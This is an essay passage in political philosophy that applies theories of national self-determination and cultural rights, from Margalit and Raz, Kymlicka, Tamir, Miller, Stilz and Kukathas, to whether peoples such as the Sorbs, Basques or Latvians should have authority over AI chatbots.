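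The risk is that mistaken grievances then count. Members of a majority might feel humiliated when the minority's language appears on road signs, and a politician who wants power for the group has reason to encourage such feelings. Margalit and Raz reply that a mistaken grievance may need a different cure, which is to correct the mistake. Suppose a forged screenshot spreads in which a chatbot appears to call a small nation a nation of thieves. People do feel insulted, but the remedy is to expose the forgery, since changing the chatbot would not help.

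Margalit and Raz admit that correction doesn't always work, and that people's responses, justified or not, determine up to a point how well off they are. That seems right about well-being, but it doesn't follow that anyone has wronged them or owes them what they ask for. The majority's distress at the road signs is a reason to explain the signs patiently, not to take them down. Margalit and Raz leave room for this answer, because they also require a group to consider the interests of everyone else its decisions affect.

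### Kymlicka's use of Rawls

Kymlicka had reached a similar conclusion in 1989 by a different argument, which draws on Rawls. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He thinks self-respect is the most important of the primary goods they would want. *Culture and the Abstract Individual* (Bogoros, 1994), a master's thesis on Kymlicka's book, explains that self-respect in this sense has two parts. A person with self-respect believes that her plan of life is worth carrying out and is confident that she can carry it out. Without the belief, nothing seems worth doing. Rawls adds that people can hardly sustain this belief alone, because they need others whom they respect to appreciate what they do.

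Kymlicka argues that people find such others in their cultural community, where they share standards and practices. If self-respect is a primary good and cultural membership is one of its main supports, people choosing principles as Rawls describes would want to secure cultural membership too. Spinner-Halev reads Kymlicka as saying that members of a minority may lose self-respect when the majority ridicules or ignores them, especially if their group is small and struggling to survive.

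Bogoros objects that other communities might affirm a person's worth just as well. A Cree biologist might get all the appreciation she needs from other biologists. So Bogoros thinks Kymlicka must add that one's own culture gives options their meaning, which brings back the freedom argument and its difficulties. Rawls's condition, that people need appreciation from those they respect, creates a second problem. A minority's members can get that appreciation from each other, so it isn't obvious why the scorn of outsiders should damage them.

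In his essay *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor suggests how self-respect could depend on the standing of one's group. People may adopt the demeaning picture that others have of them. He reports the argument that white society has for generations projected such an image of black people, that some black people have been unable to resist adopting it, and that they may then fail to take new opportunities even after other obstacles are removed. Because this claim is only about some black people, it describes a way contempt can do harm but leaves open how often this happens.

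Kymlicka says little about how often self-respect depends on the group's standing. He concedes that the bond between self-respect and national culture doesn't hold for everyone, and suspects that it "lies deep in the human condition". Spinner-Halev finds the evidence rather weak, since Kymlicka briefly cites a single empirical book, on language. Spinner-Halev adds that many people are clearly attached to their nations, as the revival of nationalism after the fall of the Berlin Wall showed. But this attachment doesn't show that their self-respect depends on their nation's standing, since a man can love his country and be furious when foreigners insult it without thinking any less of himself.

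### A right to one's own culture

The freedom argument does not easily explain why people need the culture they already have, but an argument from identity starts with that culture. Margalit and Halbertal argue in *Liberalism and the right to culture* (1994) that people have a right to their own culture, not just to any culture. They base this right on each person's interest in keeping what they call his personality identity, the way of life and traits that are central to who he is for himself and for the other members of his group. Even a majority culture with excellent options is no substitute, because joining it would mean becoming a different sort of person.

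In the article, published in a 1994 issue of *Social Research* on liberalism, they distinguish three levels of the right. At the lowest, the group may keep its whole way of life without interference, so long as it does no harm. The next level adds recognition of that way of life by the wider society, and the highest adds support from the state. These levels would suggest different demands about AI. At the lowest level, a religious community might ask only that nobody force its schools to use a chatbot. At the next, it might ask that chatbots describe its customs with respect, and at the highest, it might ask the government to pay for a system in its own language.

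Margalit and Halbertal's cases are Israeli Arabs and ultra-Orthodox Jews. An argument from autonomy would have the same trouble with the ultra-Orthodox as with the Pueblo. Kuyurtar (2002), in *Liberalism and the Right to Culture*, raises this as a general objection to Kymlicka. Many cultures don't treat individual autonomy as a general value, but Kuyurtar thinks these cultures still matter to their members' well-being and deserve a secure place in public life.

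This makes the right broader but also riskier. A daughter who wants to leave an ultra-Orthodox community also has an interest in her identity, which may no longer be the one her parents' community is trying to preserve. If the right exists for the sake of individuals, it can't require her to keep the identity she was raised with.

### Too many groups

Margalit and Raz expect the objection that their six features fit too many groups. Social classes have them, as do some religious and racial groups, yet social classes clearly have no right to self-determination. Margalit and Raz reply that the features help to explain why self-government can be valuable, and that a group may have them and still lack the right for other reasons. Spinner-Halev thinks Kymlicka's version of the argument also covers too much, because people can feel their self-respect tied to a religion or even to a sports team.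 He suspects this is why Kymlicka quietly gave self-respect a smaller role in his 1995 book, where only a societal culture has a claim to robust support.

Perry's point that people belong to several groups also applies to self-respect. A Basque woman may take more pride in her church or her steelworks than in the Basque Country. The philosopher Michel Seymour makes a similar objection to Kymlicka in *Rethinking Political Recognition* (2003). Most citizens may want to protect their culture, but they may care just as much about other affiliations, and the state can't support every affiliation. Kymlicka therefore needs an argument for putting culture first.

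These objections seriously weaken the dignity argument if it is meant to show that nations deserve powers that other groups don't. They weaken it much less if it is meant to show only that contempt for groups is bad. A chatbot that treated a working-class accent as a sign of stupidity would do the same sort of harm as one that treated a Basque accent that way. The second claim covers both cases, but it gives peoples no special standing, because Catholics and steelworkers could complain just as Basques could.

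### From identity to a state

The philosopher Hsin-wen Lee, in *The Identity Argument for National Self-Determination*, breaks the identity argument into steps. Its defenders first claim that national identity matters greatly to people's well-being. They then claim that this identity needs institutions, because people must be able to express it in public, manage their common affairs and prevent its unintended decline. They conclude that a nation has at least a presumptive right to its own state, since only a state gives it the highest authority, the strongest protection and recognition by other countries.

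Lee grants the argument's premises but not its conclusion, which follows only if an important interest gives people a presumptive right to the best possible protection of that interest. Lee denies this in the case of nations. A state church might be one of the best ways to protect believers' interest in their faith, but hardly any liberals think believers have even a presumptive right to one.

A nationalist could reply that autonomy is different, because we let individuals run their own lives as they please unless they harm others, and nations should have the same freedom. Lee answers that we often care more that a person chooses for herself than that she chooses correctly, but that this isn't true of nations. Most liberals value a nation's autonomy for what it contributes to individuals' lives. A state also decides where to build bridges and how to run the economy, which affects people outside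 the nation as well as inside it. Lee concludes that national identity can support authority only over cultural affairs.

This is convincing against Tamir, who argues that nations need the widest possible autonomy. It is less damaging to Margalit and Raz, whom Lee also cites. They claim only that sovereignty sometimes helps a group to prosper and is sometimes indispensable, and they attach conditions to any right to decide. Lee's distinction between cultural affairs and other matters is also hard to draw. Economic policy may determine whether young people can stay in the valley where everyone speaks the language. The same chatbot writes wedding speeches and calculates doses of medicine. On Lee's view, a people's identity might give it some authority over the speeches but would give it none over the doses.

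### Demeaning a group and ignoring it

Margalit, Raz and Taylor were writing about societies, so applying their ideas to a chatbot takes some further steps. A chatbot can demean people even though it holds nobody in contempt, because Taylor is concerned with the picture that people see of themselves, and Margalit and Raz with the attitudes that surround them. An old schoolbook, for example, can give children a degrading picture of their people long after its author has died. Whether a chatbot demeans people depends on what it produces and how many people see it.

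An AI system demeans a group when its answers present the members as worth less than other people or their way of life as fit only for ridicule. It might do this openly, by calling a minority's language a peasants' dialect, or in a way that no single user could notice, such as by repeatedly giving thieves names from the same minority across many users' stories. Whether current models behave like this is an empirical question. Accurate criticism doesn't demean a nation, though a user may feel humiliated when a chatbot correctly tells him that his country's army carried out a massacre.

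Suppose instead that a chatbot can't write a decent sentence in Sorbian, the language of a small Slavic minority in Germany. Margalit and Raz recognise that neglect, like persecution, can harm a group, but the harm here is mainly that Sorbs can do less in their language. On Kymlicka's 1989 argument, Sorbs would also lose self-respect, and some may. But if every such gap were an insult, each developer would be insulting thousands of peoples.

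A gap becomes demeaning when it reflects a judgement about the group. Sorbs would have a complaint about respect if the developer had plenty of good Sorbian text but left it out because it didn't consider Sorbian worth the trouble, whereas their complaint would be about neglect if there was too little text to train on. The user sees the same bad sentence in both cases, so he may mistake a shortage of data for contempt. An honest explanation from the developer would correct that mistake, but the model's Sorbian would still be poor.

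A developer doesn't need to consult anyone to adopt a rule against demeaning any group. Applying the rule is harder, because the same nickname can be affectionate between members of a group and insulting from an outsider. To find out which names for Sorbs are insults, the developer would have to ask Sorbs, who may well disagree with each other.

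## From an interest in culture to a right to decide

A developer that asks Sorbs which nicknames insult them still decides what to do with the answers. If the Sorbs want to make that decision themselves, it won't be enough to say that they need their language and that contempt harms them. Sick people need safe medicines more than anyone else, but hardly anybody thinks patients should vote on which drugs go on sale. We leave that to a regulator because we expect it to judge better.

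A people that wants authority over an AI system has to show why the decision should be its own. Tamir, Miller, and Margalit and Raz all tried to show this for political institutions, but their claims differ considerably in strength.

### A public life of one's own

In *Liberal Nationalism*, Tamir argues that each individual has a right to their culture, because keeping one's national identity is an important part of well-being and the interest in keeping it is weighty enough to place a duty on others. But people can do little with that right on their own, since a carnival needs a crowd and a newspaper needs many subscribers.

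Tamir therefore understands national self-determination primarily as a claim to a public sphere where a nation's members can live their culture openly. She distinguishes it from self-rule, the right of individuals to take part in governing. A Basque in France can vote and stand for office like any other citizen, so he has self-rule. But the schools, courts and public holidays come from another culture, and he may reasonably feel that he lacks a public sphere for his own.

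Having its own state would give a nation the most control over its public sphere, but nations are too numerous and too mixed together for each to have one. According to a review of *Liberal Nationalism* in Publishers Weekly (1993), Tamir suggested that peoples such as the Basques and Catalans could have limited autonomy while larger alliances like the European Community linked them to others. The Israeli philosopher Chaim Gans applies a similar idea to every nation, including majorities. In *National Self-Determination: A Sub- and Inter-State Conception*, he treats self-determination as a package of privileges that each national group should have in its homeland, usually inside a state it shares with others.

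Some theorists think this misunderstands the demand. According to *National Self-Determination: Political, Not Cultural*, nations that demand self-determination are making a political claim that autonomy doesn't satisfy.

The disagreement affects what a people could ask of an AI company. Suppose a foreign company's chatbot speaks excellent Catalan, knows Catalan law and understands Catalan jokes, but no Catalan has any authority over it. On Tamir's account, it is hard to see what the Catalans lack. They can live their culture through the chatbot, much as they can buy Catalan novels from a Swedish-owned bookshop. She could reply that people need to recognise their public institutions as their own, which is a good argument about a school or a court but a strained one about a commercial product. If the Catalans' demand is political, however, it remains unmet because they have no authority over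 the chatbot.

Tamir's later book, *Why Nationalism* (2019), shifts the emphasis from minorities' cultures to what a nation-state does for its poorer citizens. She argues that globalisation has mostly rewarded people who can move, that those who can't move depend on their state, and that national feeling gives the better-off a reason to share with them. Daniel's *Liberal Nationalism and the Objectivity of National Culture* (2025) groups the book with Miller's and Kymlicka's work as arguing that liberal politics needs a national culture to succeed. This kind of argument is more useful to an existing state that wants some control over AI than to a minority inside it. A government could use it to ask who gains and who loses when a foreign chatbot replaces local clerks, a question largely separate from whether the chatbot speaks a minority language such as Basque.

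### A good that everyone can wear away

Miller writes in *On Nationality* that nations have "a good claim" to political self-determination, and that each should, as far as possible, have its own institutions for deciding matters that mainly concern its members. The rights of other groups can outweigh this claim. *Comments on National Self-Determination* distinguishes two of Miller's lines of argument. One is that states benefit nations, for example by preserving their cultures, and the other is that a common nationality benefits states by making people more willing to cooperate.

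The argument about preserving culture rests on Miller's view that a public culture is a shared good, like the small shops that a whole town may want to keep while everyone drives to the supermarket. For example, a copywriter in Riga might find that a chatbot writes better English than Latvian, and start drafting in English and having the chatbot translate. This does Latvian no harm if only she does it, but if journalists, civil servants and teachers do the same, public Latvian may begin to read like a translation. The copywriter may regret that as much as anyone, but she couldn't have prevented it by continuing to draft in Latvian herself.

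This is a good answer to a cosmopolitan who says users should choose their own settings. The copywriter can use her own settings to protect the Latvian she writes, but not the Latvian she reads on the bus, so she may have reason to want a rule that covers everybody, including her.

But the need for a common rule doesn't settle who should make it. The developer could, and so could the European Union. Miller therefore needs a further claim, that a culture's members are its best guardians. The entry *Nationalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reason, which is that even well-meaning outsiders are liable to misunderstand what a group wants or to strike the wrong balance between the things it cares about. Patten (2015), in *Self-Determination for National Minorities*, attributes a similar thought to the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who uses it to argue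 that states should generally leave each other alone.

The claim is plausible about some matters and weak about others. Latvians know better than engineers in California when a form of address is rude, or which war an old man means when he says "the war". But they have no special knowledge of how changing a model's training text affects it. They also can't easily see whether chatbots are changing how Latvians write, because each of them sees only a few people's writing. So members of a culture are well placed to say what would count as a loss, but they may need outside help to find out whether that loss is happening.

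Critics also object to the idea that members can look after a national culture by deliberate decision. Daniel reports Gerson and Rubin's argument that a national culture depends on remaining partly hidden from public debate, because much of it seems self-evident only until somebody examines it. Liberal nationalists reply that citizens can debate their icons and customs, and change them. A government that wanted a chatbot to respect the nation's values would have to list them, and people could then dispute the list. That seems healthier than leaving the values unspoken, though a list that suited one government might be hard to remove later.

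Miller also uses public culture to make a much more controversial argument. In *Immigration: The Case for Limits*, quoted on the website Open Borders, he defends a nation's right to turn migrants away to preserve cultural continuity. Many people reject this argument because the migrants may lose their best chance of a decent life. A company that has to adjust a chatbot loses some money and convenience. Someone can therefore reject Miller's argument when it is applied to immigration but accept it for software, as long as the adjustment doesn't take anything important from users.

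### Trust between strangers

Miller's other argument is about trust. A welfare state takes money from people who are doing well and gives it to people they will never meet. Miller thinks the better-off will agree to this only if they trust the recipients to do the same for them if their positions were reversed, and that this trust is found mainly among fellow nationals. He gives the example of Yugoslavia, where rich Slovenes were reluctant to pay for Serbs. He thinks democratic debate needs similar trust, because people have to make concessions in good faith to opponents who might not return them.

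Lee, who criticizes the identity argument in a similar way, examines these claims in *The Instrumental Value Arguments for National Self-Determination*. She accepts that governments can't secure cooperation through punishment alone, because punishment works only where most people already cooperate. But she doubts that nationality creates the right sort of trust. In a country where everyone has always got things done by going around official channels, people may trust their compatriots and still distrust any government their compatriots run. Members of a clan or a religion often trust each other more than members of a nation do, yet we don't conclude that clans should have states.

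Maguire (2022) responds to the comparison with religions in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*. He argues that a religious identity is too narrow to unite a varied population, so a religious group that set up a state would wrong the minorities living in it, whereas a nation need not. This explains why we might prefer nations to religious groups as the basis for a state, but it doesn't show that nations produce the trust Miller relies on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence on whether national identity increases trust or support for redistribution is mixed. *Comments on National Self-Determination* also points out that institutions may create a national identity instead of growing out of one. In that case, a state might produce the trust it needs among people who don't yet share a nationality.

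The trust argument is a poor basis for a claim over AI. To use it, a people would have to show that a chatbot weakens its members' shared identity, and that they trust each other less as a result. Researchers haven't settled how identity and trust are connected, even for states. The argument about a shared good requires only that many individual choices are wearing down something most members want to keep.

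### Who is to decide?

Margalit and Raz separate the value of self-government from the right to self-determination. Self-government may be good or bad for a group, depending on the circumstances. The right concerns the question "who is to decide?", and if a group has it, the group's decision binds others even when it is mistaken. They mention in a footnote that there could instead be a right to self-government whenever the case for it is sound. A people with that right would be owed a good outcome but couldn't insist on its own judgement of what is good. Similarly, Sorbs might have a right to a chatbot that writes decent Sorbian without having the right to decide what it says.

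On their view, a group's self-government is valuable only as a means to its prosperity and self-respect. Persecution is the obvious reason for wanting it, but a minority that was never persecuted may also need independence, because the majority is so ignorant of it or indifferent to it that nothing else will help. Persecution doesn't always justify independence, since there may be other ways to stop it, and independence could bring economic decline or disorder that leaves everyone worse off.

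Other defenders of self-determination think it is also valuable in itself. Margalit and Raz state and reject what they consider the most promising argument for this view. The argument is that people's well-being depends on being able to express their membership of a group, and that they need to express it in public. Since public life includes politics, the group needs a political life of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless attributes this argument to them.

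They agree that people need to take part openly in their group's culture and that politics must be open to anyone who wants to fight for the group's interests. But they consider politics optional except in moral crises, such as the rise of Nazism in Weimar Germany. In normal times, someone can show what he belongs to by running a club or following the local arts. Those who want to take part in politics can do so in a state that several nations share. A Welsh member of the British parliament, for example, can spend her whole career fighting for Wales. If prejudice makes this impossible, the group has a reason to govern itself, but the reason is again that self-government would spare its members harm.

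If Margalit and Raz are right, a government that wants a national AI system mainly as an expression of the nation has to say what the system would do for people that a foreign one wouldn't.

Margalit and Raz give two reasons for a group's right to decide whether to become independent. Its members are usually best placed to judge whether the group will suffer without independence, and no impartial body exists that could judge for them and enforce its verdict. They say an international tribunal would be far better than letting each group judge its own case, but they see no prospect of one.

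### The conditions, applied to a chatbot

Margalit and Raz discussed only the grounds of the right. They set aside claims against multinational companies because those claims also depend on what being a self-governing state entails. Anyone applying their arguments to a foreign company's chatbot therefore has to ask whether the reasons behind their conditions still hold.

A people with its own state may hardly need the right to self-determination to govern AI. Its state already regulates toys, medicines and television, and it needs no theory of nationhood to regulate software. Margalit and Raz describe self-government as control over whatever is a proper matter for political decision, and they note that some liberal views exclude certain matters. What an AI tutor teaches in a public school is clearly a proper matter, but what a chatbot says in private to a man wondering whether to leave his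 wife may not be. The right matters more for a people without a state, which has to explain why it should decide instead of the government it lives under.

Margalit and Raz hold that a group has the right to found a state only if an overwhelming majority has a lasting wish for independence, because independence is very hard to undo. A group can leave a state by its own decision, but it can't rejoin without the other side's agreement. By the same reasoning, an ordinary vote in an elected council should be enough for a choice that is easy to reverse, such as the instructions for a school's chatbot, which the school can change over the summer holidays. It would not be enough for a choice that is hard to reverse, such as making every public office depend on one system for twenty years.

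The group must also be a substantial majority in a territory. Margalit and Raz want to avoid replacing one unhappy minority with another, and they think local culture and custom are what a territory's inhabitants can most realistically protect. A people that is a majority nowhere has no right to self-determination, although others should still consider its interests. This condition applies to AI only in part. A chatbot can follow different instructions in different languages, so the Roma, who are a minority in every country, could have a say over its answers in Romani without binding their neighbours. But if a town's welfare office uses one system with the same rules for everybody, one group's decision binds the others, who have the same complaint as a minority in a new state.

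The requirement that a group act for the right reasons applies in full to AI. Margalit and Raz's example is Katanga, a mineral-rich province that tried to break away from the Congo in 1960. In their view, it could not claim self-determination to keep control of its uranium mines. A group may misjudge what its prosperity and self-respect require, but it must be trying to protect them. A minister who says that AI endangers the national language may want to help a relative's software company, and another may want to stop a chatbot from mentioning a massacre. Motives are often mixed, however, and the condition is hard to enforce. Margalit and Raz would have international bodies check that groups keep within the limits of the right, but it isn't clear who would do this for AI.

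They also require the group to be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights. This matters at least as much with a chatbot, because people ask chatbots about things they would never raise with a neighbour, and a council with power over the chatbot's answers might also want to read what people ask it.

Finally, secession must not gravely damage other countries. To prevent this, a new state might have to sign a free-trade agreement or keep its troops out of a border region. But some interests don't count against secession. If Scotland meets the other conditions, the English can't keep it in the Union just because they prefer being British to being merely English. Similarly, if users elsewhere would like a single model for all humanity, that preference shouldn't decide how the model addresses a Latvian pensioner. They would have a better complaint if Latvia's demand made the model worse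 for them, as it might if the developer had to retrain a model that everyone shares.

A right to self-determination also has to give somebody a duty. For Margalit and Raz, this is mainly a duty not to obstruct the group, and it falls mostly on the state that governs the territory. They say states may also have a duty to help, but leave its extent open. A company that sued a people's schools for switching to another chatbot would be obstructing them. It is much less clear that a company would be doing anything wrong if it refused to help by declining to spend millions of dollars on improving its chatbot's Latvian. The argument therefore gives a people more support for refusing a product than for demanding that its maker improve it.

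The argument from the lack of an impartial judge may not apply to AI either. Courts and regulators can give orders to companies that do business in their territory. A minority in a well-run country could take its complaint about a chatbot to one of them, which is closer to the arrangement Margalit and Raz said they would prefer. A minority has a better case for deciding by itself if its government is hostile, or if courts and regulators cannot reach the company.

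### Asking for less than a state

The conditions for founding a state are demanding because doing so is costly, hard to reverse and binding on people who never agreed to it. A power with fewer of these features needs less justification. A say over a chatbot is a far smaller power than statehood, so it would be odd to hold it to the same standard.

Patten defends a moderate nationalism along these lines. He thinks a national minority can be self-determining without a state, through a federal system, a regional government or even institutions not tied to a territory. But in his view, even a people with limited powers must be free from outside interference and make its decisions through democratic or similarly inclusive institutions. It isn't enough that its rulers belong to the nation. A language council that appoints its own successors would fail this test even if it controlled only a chatbot's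 vocabulary.

A power can also be small in scope and still seriously harm one person. A new state that guarantees free speech may change little for a gay teenager. A council with authority only over a chatbot could do him more harm, if the chatbot is the one place where he dares to ask a question and the council forbids it to answer. So the requirement to respect basic rights shouldn't weaken because a group asks for less power.

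### If the developer gets everything right

Suppose a foreign company hires the best Basque linguists, listens to poets and teenagers, and builds a chatbot that Basques like. Margalit and Raz give weight to whether people feel at home, and these Basques do. The company has judged their interests well, so there seems to be no reason left for Basques to control the chatbot.

The political philosopher Anna Stilz raises a similar problem in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), where she asks what would be wrong with a colonial government that protected its subjects' basic rights. If a government only has to serve people well, nothing seems wrong with such a government, which most people find hard to accept. Stilz thinks the mistake is to see people only as "takers", who benefit from institutions, when they also have an interest in being "makers", who create institutions together.

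Giving everyone a vote doesn't solve the problem. Stilz imagines that France had overthrown Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya and given Libyans the same rights as the French. Suppose France had first held a single referendum across both countries, and the far more numerous French had decided the result. Every Libyan would have had a vote, but the annexation would still seem wrong, because Libya had no separate say.

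On what Stilz calls the associative view, people have an interest in their community's self-determination when they have built political institutions together, those institutions can protect basic rights, and most people willingly affirm them. Citizens obey laws, pay taxes and serve on juries knowing that others do their part too, so a state they support is in a sense their own work. She contrasts them with Albert Einstein, who reportedly compared belonging to a state to doing business with a life insurance company. Someone with that attitude wouldn't mind if an equally just foreign government took over, but she thinks most people would mind a great deal.

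When a group concentrated in one territory can't affirm the state it lives in, Stilz thinks it has some claim to institutions of its own. The claim is strongest after a history of oppression. She compares such a group to a woman whose husband used to drink. Even if he is now sober and loving, we understand if she still wants to leave. Scots and Quebecers have a weaker claim, because they are alienated without a comparable history, and more autonomy within the state may be enough for them. In either case the group must have representative institutions, which can include a political party or a liberation movement.

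None of this depends on a shared culture. Stilz rejects the idea that a state should belong to one cultural nation, because this implies that citizens outside that nation have a lesser stake in the state. Belgians, Indians and Canadians can each be a people in her sense. A cosmopolitan can accept her view more easily because it appeals to what individuals do together and gives no special weight to nations.

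Stilz's view is hard to extend to a privately used chatbot. Users don't build the system together or obey its laws, and they can stop using it, which citizens can't easily do with a state. Basques wrote the Basque text the model learned from, but a man who posted his grandmother's recipe for salt cod in 2009 wasn't taking part in a joint project to build a chatbot. Most people's relationship with an AI company is like their relationship with an insurer. So if Basques have no complaint about how the chatbot serves them, Stilz's view gives them no other grounds for complaint.

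Public institutions such as schools are different, because citizens run and pay for them together. If a company's system starts deciding what a school's pupils learn and how its teachers mark them, the citizens have lost part of their role as makers, however good the decisions are. Here the associative view explains more clearly than Margalit and Raz do why the developer's good judgement isn't enough. It also gives the decision to a different group. In Bilbao, a nurse from Morocco who has become a citizen would have the same share in the decision as a woman whose ancestors all spoke Basque. Margalit and Raz would give the right to the Basques as a group, which requires some way of telling who they are.

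## Identifying the people and who may speak for it

One could define Basques as people who speak Basque, have Basque ancestors or live in the Basque Country. A man who speaks only Spanish but whose family has always lived in Bilbao is Basque by ancestry and residence but not by language. Margalit and Raz rely on mutual recognition, so he is Basque if other Basques regard him as one. That works well enough in ordinary life, where little depends on the doubtful cases. But when the group has power to share among its members, this test lets existing members decide who gets a share.

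Claimants also differ in kind. A state such as Latvia has courts and regulators and can give companies orders. Its majority nation usually gets what it wants through the state and rarely needs a claim of its own, although it may present its wishes as the whole country's. A national minority such as the Sorbs has a homeland and a culture but no state. Indigenous peoples are in a similar position, and Kymlicka counts them as national minorities, but settlers have usually taken much of their land and broken up their institutions. An immigrant community, such as Turks in Germany, comes from a country where its language is safe. An immigrant community may also be a diaspora. Turks in Berlin are immigrants to Germany and a diaspora to Turkey, so they may want things from one government while the other claims to speak for them.

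### National minorities and immigrants

Kymlicka gives these groups different rights. According to Kukathas's account of the theory in *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (1997), national minorities can claim self-government, meaning political power over a unit that they largely control and that roughly matches their homeland. Immigrants can claim what Kymlicka calls polyethnic rights, which let them keep their traditions while they join the wider society. For example, a Sikh may ride a motorcycle in his turban where the law requires everyone else to wear a helmet. Either kind of group may also get temporary special representation in politics if it is systematically disadvantaged.

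Kymlicka's reason is that national minorities already had a working societal culture when a larger state absorbed them, often by conquest, and they want to keep running it. Most immigrants chose to leave theirs, and they want fair terms in the new country's institutions but don't usually ask for separate ones.

Critics have attacked the claim about choice. Herr (2007), in *Liberal Multiculturalism*, notes that the political theorist Iris Marion Young challenged Kymlicka on it in 1997. Refugees didn't choose to emigrate, and neither did children whose parents took them along. Kukathas adds that some members of national minorities do choose their position, such as the many Québécois who could live simply as Canadians but prefer to keep their heritage. He also doesn't think that having a societal culture separates national minorities from immigrants. By that measure, Chinese Malaysians would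 be the national minority rather than the Ngarrindjeri, an Aboriginal people of South Australia. Chinese Malaysians descend from immigrants, but they have their own schools, newspapers, broadcasters and businesses. The Ngarrindjeri have shared memories but no such institutions, and those who want to live by their traditions must first learn them.

Watson (2009), in *Culture, Autonomy, and Nationhood*, criticises much of Kymlicka's theory but defends treating the two kinds of group differently. One can defend this without saying that immigrants have waived anything, because people who already run schools and courts in their own language lose more when someone else takes over than people who never ran any. But that reason also applies to the Chinese Malaysians, so the line falls in a different place from Kymlicka's.

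It may be better to sort claims by what is being asked for than by who is asking. The political theorist Jacob Levy complains that sorting them by the kind of group hides differences between the things one group can ask for, and separates similar claims made by different groups. A Sorbian council that wants to control the AI tutor in Sorbian schools is asking to govern something. A Sorbian patient and a Turkish patient who each want the hospital's chatbot to understand them are asking for the same thing, and it would be strange to make the answer depend on their family histories.

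Language models also undermine the expectation that immigrants leave their language's resources behind while a national minority keeps some of its own. Models learn from text written anywhere, and far more has been written in Turkish than in Sorbian. The Turkish patient may therefore get a much better chatbot in her language than the Sorb gets in Sorbian.

### One model for a whole language area

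Self-government usually applies to a territory, and Margalit and Raz require one. This makes sense for a school or a road, but one model can serve everyone who writes Portuguese, whether in Brazil, Portugal, Angola or Mozambique. If Portugal's government could decide how the model writes Portuguese, it would also be deciding for Brazilians, who outnumber the Portuguese by about twenty to one.

A developer can give different groups of users different answers only if it can tell the groups apart. Suppose it wants to respect the wishes of Kurds, most of whom live in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. If it goes by location, a Kurd in Diyarbakır gets the answers Turkey has asked for. If it goes by language, it misses Kurds who write in Turkish. It could ask users whether they are Kurdish, but few people want to tell a foreign company their ethnicity, and in some places doing so could be dangerous.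 It is therefore easier to give a people a say over a chatbot provided by its own schools or clinics, which already know whom they serve, than over one that people use at home.

Diasporas show why language is a bad substitute for territory. If Turkey's government had authority over every answer in Turkish, it would still control what a chatbot told a journalist in Turkish after she had fled from Ankara to Berlin. She has an interest in the future of Turkish and might like a voice in questions of vocabulary, but that doesn't give the government she fled a right to decide for her.

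Another problem with territory is that the people inside it change. Baycan-Herzog criticises Kymlicka for treating political units as stable. When Britain rewrote its nationality laws, its borders hardly moved, but Commonwealth citizens who had been legitimate members became immigrants. After Brexit, the same happened to people from the European Union. She also notes that a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreigners. A Swiss AI policy that consulted only citizens would leave them out.

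This means a government can't use the electoral register to identify everyone its AI policy affects. But this doesn't refute Kymlicka's claim that democracies need agreement about which people and territory belong together, because citizens can agree on that while they argue about who may join.

### When the government is not the people

A government's claim to regulate AI rests on its authority over everyone in its territory, whereas a people's claim rests on what its members need from their culture. Ministers have a reason to present the government's claim as the people's. A minister who wants chatbots to praise the ruling party's founder will say that the nation demands it. One test is whether the opposition would make the same request if it won the next election. If it wouldn't, the request probably comes from the government rather than the people.

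Sometimes one government rules over people who don't agree that they are one people. Kymlicka gives the example of Northern Ireland, where republicans and unionists both accept democracy but disagree about whether the territory belongs with Ireland or with Britain. An AI tutor there has to decide whether to call a city Derry or Londonderry. Counting votes won't settle which name is right, because the two sides disagree about whose votes should count. The British government has legal authority over the schools, but it would be rash to say that the government speaks for the people of Northern Ireland on the city's name. The tutor could use both names.

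Kymlicka thinks such cases are rare in Western democracies because states have taught most citizens a "story of peoplehood", an account of why this group belongs together on this land. These states have often suppressed rival stories, sometimes violently. So when nobody disputes a government's claim to speak for a single people, it is worth checking whether the state suppressed groups that once did.

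### Choosing a spokesman

A people needs a body to speak for it, and it matters who gave that body its authority, who can take that authority away, and what happens to members of the people who disagree with it.

An elected parliament does well on the first two counts. The Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe, elect separate parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and a voter who dislikes her parliament's position on AI can vote for other candidates at the next election. But an election needs an electoral roll, so somebody still has to decide who is Sámi. Outsiders may also never hear the views of members who lose a vote.

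A language academy usually gets its authority from a statute or from its members' learning. It is the right body to ask whether a chatbot's grammar is correct. But ordinary speakers usually can't remove its members, who may dislike the way teenagers talk. Nobody chose the members for their views on marriage or religion, and they have no special standing to say what advice a chatbot should give.

A community trust's authority comes from what it holds. Suppose it owns recordings of elderly speakers and a developer wants to train a model on them. The trustees can refuse or set conditions without claiming to represent the whole people, and they have legal duties that a court can enforce. Their position is strong as long as they keep to the recordings, but weak if they start telling the developer what members of the community think about a subject such as divorce.

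A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to discuss a question and make recommendations. Nobody elects its members, and they disband afterwards, so nobody can hold them to account if their advice turns out badly. That makes an assembly a poor body to give a permanent power. But it is the best of these bodies for discovering disagreement, because a lottery will pick people whom no party leader or elder would have put forward, such as parents who want their children taught in the majority language. A parliament could ask for the assembly's advice and then answer to voters for the decision.

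### Kukathas's case against cultural rights

All these bodies need a group to speak for, and Kukathas doubts that groups are definite enough to have rights. He thinks politics and law create group identity at least as much as culture does. The Pueblo speak several mutually unintelligible languages, and after uniting in 1680 they did not unite again until 1920, when a bill in Congress threatened their land. Aboriginal Australians, he says, have "a common cause, but not a common culture." If the law gives rights to certain kinds of group, people will describe themselves as groups of those kinds. The law may then preserve a grouping that would otherwise have changed, and tie its members' interests to the views of its leaders.

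Kukathas mentions a group of Ngarrindjeri women who disputed politically sensitive claims about their people's culture, and whom the Aboriginal political leadership opposed. Whoever was right about the culture, a developer that consulted only the leadership might never have learned of the dispute.

He doesn't conclude that the state should reform minorities from outside. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh places liberals on a scale by how much they ask of minority communities. Kukathas asks communities to let dissenting members leave, while Kymlicka also asks them to respect the basic liberties of those who stay.

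Kymlicka can reply that nobody can avoid favouring some groups. Just as a state has to choose its official languages, a developer has to choose which languages to test its model in. If it ignores the Sorbs because it is unclear who is Sorbian, they will be left with a model tested in German, though it isn't always clear who is German either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refusing all group rights leaves every group equal. But a power given to a group could still outlast the group or serve only its leaders, so a people's power over an AI system should come up for renewal, and members should be able to leave the group's roll without anyone's permission.

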